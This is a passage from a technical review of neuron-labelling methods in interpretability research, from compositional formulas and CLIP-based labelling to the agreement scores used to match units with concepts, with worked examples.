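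$$\frac{I+i}{M+E+e}$$

This is higher than the old score whenever $i/e$ is greater than the old IoU. If the old IoU is 0.05, the added concept needs just over one pixel inside the mask for every 20 outside it, so the score can rise even if the unit is inactive on about 95 per cent of the concept's pixels.

With a mask that covers 0.5 per cent of all pixels, an average concept would not meet the condition by chance. But the search chooses from more than a thousand concepts, and some occur in so few images that one large active region can be enough to meet it. La Rosa and Gilpin write that the maximum IoU would converge to 1 if formulas could have any length. The actual limit must be lower, because no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels when only one is in the mask. Even so, higher scores for longer formulas are weak evidence that the formulas describe the unit better.

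La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured what else changes when labels get longer. On a ResNet-18, lengthening the labels from one concept to three raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08. The share of the mask inside the label rose only from 0.14 to 0.15, while the share of the label inside the mask rose from 0.15 to 0.18. They attribute the higher IoU to the longer labels.

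Formulas that combine concepts probably score higher partly because of their size. IoU is low when the formula covers a much smaller or larger share of the pixels than the unit's mask. If the two overlap only by chance, shares of 0.25 and 0.04 give an IoU of 0.036, while two shares of 0.145, which have the same average, give 0.078. A formula can grow with OR or shrink with AND NOT until it covers about as much area as the mask. This raises the score without necessarily capturing more of what the unit responds to.

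When Mu and Andreas labelled units with single concepts, only 42 per cent of the labels belonged to just one unit. This rose to 97 per cent with three concepts and 100 per cent with ten. They take this to show that units are specialised, but with billions of formulas available, two units that differ only by noise would probably also receive different labels.

The main experiments in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* lack two controls that would help to settle how much of the gain is real. They don't run the search on units with random activations to see how high the IoU rises there, and they don't find formulas on half of the images and score them on the other half. They limit formulas to ten concepts but have no penalty for each concept added, so a concept that raises the IoU by a tiny amount still gets into the label. This could also inflate the number of units that seem polysemantic,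 because a ten-concept formula can easily include unrelated concepts.

### Labels for weaker activations

La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, although for a different purpose. They wanted to label all of a unit's activations, whereas the earlier methods use only the top 0.5 per cent. Their method sorts a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, and then searches for a three-concept formula for each range.

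Five searches per unit would take too long with the original procedure. The method therefore first estimates the highest IoU that each candidate could have, using the sizes and positions of the labelled regions, and computes the exact score only for candidates that might score highest. This reduced the average number of exact calculations in a search from about 39,700 to 129, and the time per unit from about an hour to less than two minutes.

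| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units with a default label | Predictions that changed when the range was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The lowest range has by far the highest IoU, but its labels are usually combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across many units. In the untrained networks, every range received such labels. La Rosa and colleagues call them default labels because the search converges to them when activations are random. A label with an IoU of 0.09 may therefore be informative about its unit even though one with an IoU of 0.27 can be uninformative. La Rosa and colleagues used the untrained networks to identify default labels, not to set a baseline for the highest range, so these networks do not show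 how much of the 0.08 or the 0.099 a random unit would reach.

The last column supports examining activations below the highest range, because masking a middle range changed the network's answer about as often as masking the highest. But the ranges contain different numbers of activations, so this does not show that a single weak activation matters as much as a single strong one.

Some units have related labels across all their activation ranges. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Unit 368 has unrelated labels, with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and found unrelated concepts among the labels of about 85 per cent, a count they describe as subjective.

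### Scoring whole images

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, propose INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whole images, not outlined regions. It can therefore also label units that give a single number per image. If a unit has an activation map, INVERT averages the map into one number. It then searches for a formula with beam search, as Mu and Andreas do, but scores each candidate by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This score, also used for the Jennifer Aniston cell, is about 0.5 when a match is no better than chance.

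How a label's length affects its score depends on which score is used. If two concepts have no images in common, the AUC of "A OR B" is close to the average of their separate AUCs, weighted by the number of images. Adding a lower-scoring concept therefore usually lowers the AUC, whereas it often raises the IoU. Bykov and colleagues found that in four networks trained on ImageNet, the label with the highest AUC was typically a single class.

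Such labels can be too narrow, since each class makes up only 0.1 per cent of the images. INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of the dataset that a label must cover. For unit 88 of a ResNet-18, a label for three kinds of large vehicle covered 0.3 per cent of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. A label for trucks and recreational vehicles, but not pickups, covered 0.7 per cent and had an AUC of 0.92. A broader label, for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, covered 1.6 per cent and had an AUC of 0.82. The choice among them depends on how much precision the user will give up for a more general description.

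Bykov and colleagues also test whether a label could be due to chance, using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of values tends to be larger than another. A deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels for the same unit all had p-values below 0.005. But the test is designed for a label chosen in advance, and INVERT picks the best of many. Its list contains 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, so at the usual 5 per cent level, a unit with random activations would show a "significant" difference for about 74 of the 1,473.

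Chance still cannot explain the highest scores. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 images. For a random unit, the best of the 1,000 classes would have an AUC of roughly 0.63, well below the scores for unit 88. The p-value is a weak check here, and the AUC is more informative.

Bykov and colleagues also tested both methods on the output units of image classifiers, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of these units, depending on the network, and Network Dissection for 19 to 20 per cent. The test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because it had to use rectangular boxes instead of outlines, and the units had no activation maps. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, INVERT scored 99 and 95 per cent, and Network Dissection scored about 95 per cent on both.

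INVERT cannot label a unit with a concept that is missing from its dataset. It labelled one unit "African chameleon" until Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The label then changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. A longer formula of animal names would not have shown that the unit responds to Chinese text.

### Weighted sums of concepts

A logical formula describes a unit as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that this discards too much information. They switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the channel's total effect, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent. They also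 find the clustered labels hard to understand, since each unit gets five formulas of three concepts, or 15 concepts in all.

Their alternative is to predict the activation itself as a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose a unit's label is "3 × snow + 1 × dog". A picture with a snow probability of 0.9 and a dog probability of 0.5 gets a predicted activation of 3.2, and a picture that certainly shows a dog and no snow gets 1. A real channel, number 136, behaves somewhat like this, with its highest activations for snow and skiing and lower ones for dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the highest activations miss the animals.

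The method first fits weights for all the concepts at once, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. It then builds the label one concept at a time, each time trying the ten available concepts with the largest weights and adding the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the improvement is smaller than a set tolerance. This stopping rule works as a length penalty, which Compositional Explanations lacks.

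Oikarinen and Weng also split the images, using 70 per cent to find the label, 10 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for the final test. Longer labels have no built-in advantage on the test images, because a concept that fits only a quirk of the first group will not help there and may lower the score. For the ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on the test images was 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels, 0.29 for weighted sums based on human labels and 0.38 for weighted sums based on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

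The gain holds on new images, but it does not come only from having several concepts. The weighted sums were fitted to the whole range of activations, which the correlation also measures, while Network Dissection uses only the highest activations. The main comparison also includes no logical formulas, so it does not show whether a weighted sum is better than a formula of the same length.

Oikarinen and Weng then replaced each channel's activations with those predicted from its label and measured how well the network's loss was preserved. A perfect label would score 1, and replacing the activations with their average would score 0. The best weighted sums averaged 0.07, and Network Dissection's labels averaged 0.02. Even with up to ten concepts, the labels capture little of what a channel contributes to the output. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

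### Labels from a hierarchy of classes

Concept Induction gets broader labels from a large hierarchy of classes instead of long formulas. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. If a unit responds to chairs, tables and beds, a hierarchy can provide the label "furniture", while a formula would have to list all three.

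*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes the procedure, which treats images that activate a unit strongly as positive examples and images that activate it weakly as negative ones. It links the objects people have marked in each image to classes in the hierarchy with exactly the same name. A reasoning program called ECII then searches for a description that comes as close as possible to being true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Most labels in the published examples are short. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports "building" for one unit and "footboard, chain" for another, where the comma means AND.

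The program can use only those of the two million classes that it can reach from the marked objects. The hierarchy adds more general words for things that people have labelled, but it cannot supply a word for something nobody marked, such as the vertical rails.

Searching so many classes also makes chance matches likely, so Concept Induction tests each label on new images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) retrieves images using the label as the search term and confirms the label only if at least 80 per cent of them activate the unit. A unit that is active on almost every image would pass this test with any label. The study therefore also compares the unit's activations on these images with its activations on images retrieved for other units' labels, and tests whether the difference is statistically significant. A significant difference can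 still be small, so on many images another label may do nearly as well as the confirmed one.

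## Using a pretrained model in place of human labels

The methods described so far need images in which people, or a model trained on outlines drawn by people, have marked the concepts. A vision-language model removes this need because it can estimate how well any word fits any image.

### What CLIP computes

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the other turns a text into an embedding with the same number of entries. The similarity of two embeddings is their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries after both embeddings are scaled to length 1. It lies between −1 and 1.

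CLIP was trained on a very large number of image-text pairs. Each training step adjusts its weights on a batch of pairs so that the embeddings of matching images and texts become more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar. After training, it can classify an image using any set of class names, by embedding the names and choosing the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

The similarity reflects how likely a text is to accompany an image, which differs slightly from whether the image contains a concept. Zebras are striped, but people writing about a photograph of one are more likely to use the word "zebra" than "striped".

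### Labels from a word list

In *CLIP-Dissect*, published two years before their work on weighted sums, Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP to label units. Their method needs the network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, for which they usually took the 20,000 most common words in English. It has three steps:

1. Embed every image and every word with CLIP and compute the similarity of each pair. This gives a matrix $P$ with a row for each image and a column for each word. Each column is the concept vector of one word.
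2. Run the images through the network and record each unit's activation. If a unit has an activation map, average it into one number.
3. Compare the unit's activations with every column of the matrix, and label the unit with the word that matches best.

Here is a matrix with invented numbers for three images and three words, along with the activations of one unit:

| Image | "zebra" | "striped" | "water" | Activation |
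|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Striped shirt | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 8 |
| Lake | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0 |

Oikarinen and Weng tried four ways of comparing activations with columns and settled on soft WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information). It first converts each row of similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{a P_{x,t}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{a P_{x,t'}}}$$

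They set $a$ to 10. Each image $x$ also gets a number $q_k(x)$, the probability that it belongs to the set of images that represent unit $k$. This is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls in equal steps to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The fit of word $t$ to unit $k$ is

$$F_k(t) = \prod_x \big[\,1 + q_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\,\big]$$

An image with $q_k(x) = 0$ contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect. An image that certainly belonged to the set would contribute $p(t \mid x)$. The score compares this fit with the word's average fit over the set $C$ of all units in the layer:

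$$s(k,t) = \log F_k(t) - \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} F_j(t)\right)$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The second term penalises vague words that suit every unit.

To complete the example, let $q$ be 0.998 for the zebra, 0.97 for the shirt and 0 for the lake. Suppose the layer has one other unit, which responds most to the shirt and second most to the lake.

| | "zebra" | "striped" | "water" |
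|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the first unit | 0.126 | 0.232 | 0.020 |
| Average fit to both units | 0.084 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Score of the first unit | 0.41 | 0.29 | −1.09 |

"Striped" fits the unit best, but it also fits the other unit fairly well. The unit is therefore labeled "zebra", even though it responds almost as strongly to the shirt. In a real layer, which has hundreds of units, a unit's label also depends partly on what the other units respond to.

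Soft WPMI uses only the 100 highest-ranked images. If the probing dataset is the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images, the label depends on 0.2 per cent of them. Oikarinen and Weng later found that the same share accounts for very little of a channel's effect. Among the 100, the top few matter most. With 20,000 words, each probability is tiny, so the formula gives the first image about 15 times as much influence as the hundredth.

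The method is fast. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

### Tests on units whose class is known

Oikarinen and Weng tested *CLIP-Dissect* on the output units of classifiers, as Bykov and colleagues later did with INVERT. For a ResNet-50, they used the ImageNet validation images and took the 1,000 class names as the word list. The method gave exactly the right name to 95.0 per cent of the 1,000 output units. In a network trained on Places365, 267 output units have a class that is also a Broden concept. CLIP-Dissect named 58.1 per cent of these correctly, and Network Dissection named 43.8 per cent. Both methods used the Broden images, but only Network Dissection used their labels.

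The 95 per cent result shows that the procedure works when, as in this test, the word list contains the correct answer for every unit, the images show every class, and the classes are everyday things that CLIP recognises well. Nobody knows whether any of these conditions holds for a hidden unit.

Oikarinen and Weng also changed the words and the images. Most of the word lists lack the exact class names, so they used a separate text model, MPNet, to measure how similar each label was to the true name. Identical texts score 1.

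| Word list | Probing images | Similarity to the true name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 20,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
| 10,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.47 |
| 3,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| Broden concepts | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 20,000 common words | Broden | 0.39 |
| 20,000 common words | CIFAR-100 | 0.37 |

The same units, images and vision-language model give labels with a similarity of 0.97 or 0.42, depending on the word list. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since a list of single words has no entry for "sea lion". Accuracy also depends on the images. With the class names as the word list, it fell from 95.0 per cent to 46.2 per cent when CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of everyday things, replaced the ImageNet images.

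CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet the method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not have done this. CLIP's similarities are rarely zero, so a picture of a dolphin can count slightly in favour of "heron". This helps when the correct label is in the list of concepts. With a hidden unit, however, the user may get a label for something that none of the images show, and has no easy way to check it.

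### Labels in free text

A word list cannot contain every possible description. Several methods therefore have a model write the label.

For MILAN, published in 2022, Hernandez and colleagues collected human descriptions of the images that most activate units in several networks, and trained a model to produce such descriptions from the images. A second model estimates how common each description is overall. MILAN then uses the same WPMI idea to look for a description that is likely given the unit's images but uncommon overall.

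Its descriptions depend on which units people described for the training data. In Oikarinen and Weng's comparison, a version trained only on units from scene classifiers had trouble with things such as spiders when describing an ImageNet network. A version trained only on ImageNet units called a bus unit "vehicles". Oikarinen and Weng judged these descriptions by eye and were promoting a rival method, but one would expect such errors from a model trained on a limited set of examples.

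FALCON (Kalibhat and colleagues, 2023) also uses images that resemble a unit's highly activating images but produce low activations. It extracts words from both groups using CLIP, then removes any shared words from the description of the highly activating images. If both groups show cats, "cat" cannot explain the difference in activation. According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, only about 20 per cent of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, which is why FALCON turned to groups of neurons that are active together. Deleting a word is also crude, because the word may be partly right.

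Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues, 2024) needs no human descriptions of units. A captioning model describes each image that strongly activates the unit, and a language model reduces the captions to a few candidate labels. An image generator then draws pictures of each candidate, and the method chooses the label whose pictures activate the unit most strongly. This last step tests the unit on new images, but the candidates come only from the images that activated it most.

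MAIA (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) is an agent built from a vision-language model that can use tools and choose its next step. It can look up the images that most activate a unit, generate new ones, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. If a unit seems to respond to dogs wearing bow ties, the agent can remove the bow tie from a picture and check whether the activation falls. This is closer to an experiment than the other methods are. But the agent tests only the explanations it generates, and it depends on the image generator to produce the images it specified.

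### One language model describes another

A neuron in a language model has an activation for each word or word fragment in a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 first reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation shown next to each word fragment, and writes a short description of the neuron. In a separate step, given only the description and a passage, it predicts the neuron's activation on each fragment. The agreement score compares these predictions with the real activations and is close to 1 when they rise and fall together.

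For example, suppose the description is "names of cities" and the passage is "She moved to Paris". The predicted activations for the four words might be 0, 0, 0 and 10. The match is good if the real activations are 0, 1, 0 and 8, but much worse if the neuron also responds strongly to "moved".

In the common form, the concept vector consists of predictions that a language model makes from a free-text description. A low score may mean that the description is wrong, or that it is right but the language model applied it badly. A correct description of a subtle grammatical pattern could therefore score poorly while a vaguer one about a topic scores well.

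*Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses a similar check for images, with SigLIP predicting the activations from the label.

### Placing units in CLIP's space

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) combine a unit's images into one embedding before comparing it with the words. CLIP-Dissect instead compares each image with each word and then combines the results.

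It takes the images that activate the unit most, usually 30, and crops each one to the part that contributed to the activation. It embeds the crops with a model such as CLIP and averages the embeddings. The average, $\vartheta_k$, stands for the unit. Its score for a word with embedding $\vartheta_t$ is

$$s(k,t) = \cos(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)$$

where $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is the embedding of an empty text. The second term is the same for every word, so it cannot change which word wins. It helps to decide whether the unit gets a label at all, since a unit that is closer to the empty text than to any word on the list remains unlabelled.

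Averaging removes details that occur in only a few images, such as different backgrounds. But a unit that responds to both dogs and cars gets an embedding somewhere between the two, which may be closest to a word that fits neither. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also split the images into two groups and measure how far apart the groups' embeddings are.

Because units and texts lie in the same space, a user can also search for units by typing a word. Dreyer and colleagues typed "person" and found units of a ResNet-50 that responded to hijabs and to dark skin. They also looked for units that influenced the class "ox" but matched nothing on their list of words. They inspected these by hand and found units for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen.

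### Similar images that leave the unit inactive

A unit's top images often have more in common than the thing it responds to. If a unit responds to cardboard cartons and many of the cartons in the dataset contain cats, the average embedding may be closest to "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP), which Bouanani, Berend and colleagues published in 2026, applies FALCON's use of similar images to embeddings instead of lists of words.

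For each of the unit's top images $x^+$, CSP finds the most similar image $x^-$, according to CLIP, whose activation is below the unit's average. It then subtracts from the first embedding the part that points in the same direction as the second:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding scaled to length 1, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and $\gamma$ sets how much to remove. CSP sums the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and compares the total with each candidate label.

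As a simplified example, suppose that "cat" and "carton" are at right angles in CLIP's space and that a photograph of a cat in a carton has the embedding 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × carton, which is closer to "cat". The matching inactive image shows a cat on a sofa and has the embedding 1 × cat. The subtraction leaves 0.6 × carton with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.4 × cat + 0.6 × carton with $\gamma = 0.5$. Both results are closer to "carton" than to "cat".

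One real unit, in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations, was strongly active on images of spiders in webs. Other methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP labeled it "spider web". Pictures generated from CSP's label activated the unit more strongly than pictures generated from the other labels, and one of the images that activated it most showed a web without a spider.

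The subtraction can also remove too much. For an elephant unit, the similar but inactive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of what the elephants shared with other animals, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

In a test on skin lesions, the active and inactive images had an average similarity of 0.96. When two embeddings are that similar, full subtraction leaves only 28 per cent of the first one's length, and much of what remains may be noise. Full subtraction did worst of the five methods in this test when the labels came from the original list of eight diagnoses. Half subtraction did best after Bouanani and colleagues added labels written from both sets of images.

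The extra labels came from a vision-language model. For each unit, the model was shown nine images that activated the unit and nine that didn't, and was asked for three concepts found only in the activating images. For 200 units, this gave 529 different labels out of 600 on average, compared with 390 when the model was shown only the activating images.

Bouanani and colleagues tested the effect of the word list by adding labels of this kind to a list of ImageNet-21k class names. They generated images from the label chosen for each unit and measured the unit's mean activation on them as a share of its maximum. For a ResNet-50, the longer list raised this share from 31.1 to 38.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, while keeping the original list and switching to CSP raised it to 34.4 per cent. The extra labels helped CLIP-Dissect more than the change of method did in three of the four networks they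 tested, but made almost no difference in the fourth, a different sparse autoencoder. For many units, having the right words on the list may matter more than how the method chooses among them.

### Measuring focus without naming it

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, dispense with labels. Their MonoSemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another, whatever they show. They rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and compute a weighted average of the similarity $s_{nm}$ over all pairs of different images:

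$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

A pair counts only if both images activate the unit. The paper's text describes a weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. Under that formula, a unit that is inactive on most images could never score close to 1, yet many of the reported units do.

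The score uses no concept vector or word list, but it still needs an encoder from outside the model under study to measure how similar images are. Pach, Karthik and colleagues examined the image side of a large CLIP model and measured similarity with DINOv2, a vision model that does not use text. The score therefore shows whether a unit's images are similar in DINOv2's embeddings, even if CLIP represents them differently.

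They also repeated the measurement with a smaller CLIP model as the encoder:

| Units in the last layer | Mean score with DINOv2 | Mean score with the smaller CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Sparse autoencoder with four times as many units | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The sparse autoencoder's units score higher than the original units with either encoder, so this conclusion does not depend on DINOv2. The scores themselves vary with the encoder, so 0.48 would be high for a unit measured with DINOv2 but is typical for an original unit measured with CLIP.

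The comparison between the two kinds of unit may also exaggerate the difference. With DINOv2, the original units in every layer had an average score of 0.0135 and hardly varied. This is probably close to the similarity of two random ImageNet images. An original unit is at least slightly active on almost every image, so its average includes nearly every pair, even pairs of images that barely activate it. A sparse autoencoder's unit is zero on most images, so its average includes only a few pairs. Part of its advantage may come from this difference in weighting, even if the top images of the two units are equally alike.

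A user study, however, supports the score's ranking of units. Raters saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. In 1,000 comparisons, their majority vote agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time, but about 56 per cent of the time when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1. Scores from the smaller CLIP model agreed with the raters about as often.

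### Errors that come from the external model

Most of these methods use the unit only to choose and rank images, which the external model then describes. Two units with the same top images in the same order would therefore receive the same label, even if one responded to the animals in them and the other to the grass.

CLIP-Dissect averages each unit's activation map, which discards where in the image the unit was active, so the label reflects the most prominent thing in the picture. This probably explains some of its mistakes in early layers. It labelled one unit "underwater" when the unit more likely responds to blue, and another "zebra" when the unit more likely responds to stripes. The images that most activated the first unit may well have shown underwater scenes, and human annotators made the same mistake. CLIP-Dissect also missed that a third unit responded to white backgrounds. SemanticLens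 reduces this problem by cropping the images.

An external model can also lack the knowledge a label requires. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method may fail on a network that classifies astronomical images. Bouanani and colleagues found that the vision-language models they had used for ordinary photographs wrote generic, non-medical labels for skin lesions, so they used GPT-5.2 for that test.

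A gap in the pretrained model's knowledge is harder to notice when it results in a missing label. Dreyer and colleagues found no unit in their ResNet-50 that matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, and concluded that the network had not learned them. They may be right, or Mobile-CLIP, the encoder they used, may be poor at telling these breeds apart. One could test both explanations by checking whether Mobile-CLIP recognises photographs of Angus cattle and whether any ResNet-50 unit responds to them.

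If the external model is closely related to the one under study, it may also make the same mistakes. In their skin-lesion test, Bouanani and colleagues labelled the units of WhyLesion-CLIP and appear to have used the same model as the encoder that compared images with labels. If WhyLesion-CLIP confuses two kinds of lesion, its units will respond to both, and its embeddings will make images of the two look like a single concept. The researchers scored the labels with a different dermatology model, DermLIP, which can catch such an error only if it does not make the same one.

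Changing the encoder is the most direct way to see how much a result depends on it. Dreyer and colleagues compared four encoders with people's judgements of how similar two units' images were. Agreement varied by encoder and was generally better for the newer CLIP models. That test concerned similarity between units; to test labels, one could name the same units with two vision-language models and count how many names changed. Oikarinen and Weng point out that a better model could replace CLIP without any other change to their method, but they did not measure how many labels would stay the same.

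## Which score to use for agreement

Even when a unit's activations and the concept vector are fixed, the label can depend on the agreement score. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in AlexNet that seems to respond to monarch butterflies. Among 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly, the 60 that activated the unit most strongly included 59 of monarchs. In the 2014 study of scene classifiers, a theme had to fit more than three quarters of a unit's top images, so by that standard the unit is a butterfly detector. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of monarchs. Of the 1,182 outside the top 60, 72 did not activate the unit at all.

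### Scores that count inputs

The simplest scores treat activations and concepts as yes or no. The unit counts as active on an input if its activation is above a threshold, set here to include the top 60 inputs. Let $B$ be the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, $U$ the number where only the unit is active, $C$ the number where only the concept is present, and $N$ the number with neither. For the butterfly unit, $B$ = 59, $U$ = 1, $C$ = 1,182 and $N$ = 720,294.

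| Score | Formula | Butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $B/(B+U)$ | 0.98 |
| Precision | $B/(B+C)$ | 0.05 |
| F1 | $2B/(2B+U+C)$ | 0.09 |
| IoU | $B/(B+U+C)$ | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | $(B+N)/(B+U+C+N)$ | 0.998 |

Recall is the share of active inputs that have the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. It equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the unit and the concept agree. It is high here because almost every photograph neither shows a monarch nor activates the unit. A label that applied to no photograph would have an even higher accuracy, 0.9999, because it would be wrong only about the 60 photographs that activate the unit.

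The meanings of "recall" and "precision" depend on whether the label or the unit is treated as the prediction. The table follows Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. The more usual view treats the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. Gale and colleagues therefore report 0.98 as the butterfly unit's precision, and the 2014 study used the word in the same way. F1, IoU and accuracy are the same under either convention.

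### Scores that use graded values

A threshold discards the difference between a strong activation and a weak one. Several other scores keep it.

The AUC also comes in two versions. Oikarinen and colleagues define AUC as the chance that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one. Their "inverse AUC" instead compares the activations of inputs with and without the concept. This second version was used for the Jennifer Aniston cell and for INVERT's labels.

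The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is a sum computed while gradually lowering a cut-off on the inputs' concept values, starting from the highest. Each step adds the precision at that cut-off multiplied by the gain in recall.

Correlation measures whether activations and concept values rise and fall together:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

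Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Cosine similarity, which is used to compare CLIP's embeddings, equals the correlation if one first subtracts each list's mean.

The mean activation difference (MAD) is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses a related index, which divides the difference between two such averages by their sum. Gale and colleagues found an index of 0.92 for the butterfly unit, so its average activation on photographs of monarchs was about 24 times its average on other photographs.

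### The pets example

To explain the problem with recall and precision, Oikarinen and colleagues use the six pictures introduced earlier (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a unit that is active only on the three pets. They give recall, precision and IoU for each label, and the other scores can be calculated from the same lists.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
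|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

Recall is as high for "animal" as for "pet", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. Precision is as high for "dog" as for "pet", because every dog activates the unit. The correlation for "animal" is undefined, because the concept vector has the same value for all six pictures.

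The label with the highest accuracy is the right one here. Accuracy is unreliable only when the concept is rare, and in this example half the pictures show a pet.

### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues use NeuronEval, their name for the common form introduced earlier, to change the score while keeping everything else the same. They found that earlier studies typically used one or two scores without explaining the choice, and they propose two checks that any score should pass.

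The Missing Labels Test starts with the correct concept vector for a unit and deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, to represent a concept that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels to random inputs until their number has roughly doubled, to represent a concept that is too broad. The agreement score should fall in both tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and count the units for which the score falls by more than 0.001. A score passes if it falls by that much for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests. They ran the tests on simulated units that match a concept perfectly and on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird features and two versions of GPT-2.

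Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 inputs out of 10,000 that have its concept, so every score in the next table starts at 1. Doubling the number of labels adds 10 wrong ones. The unit and the labels still agree on the other 9,990 inputs, so accuracy only falls to 0.999. IoU ignores the inputs with neither an activation nor a label, so it falls to 10/20, or 0.5.

| Score | After halving the labels | After doubling the labels |
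|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |

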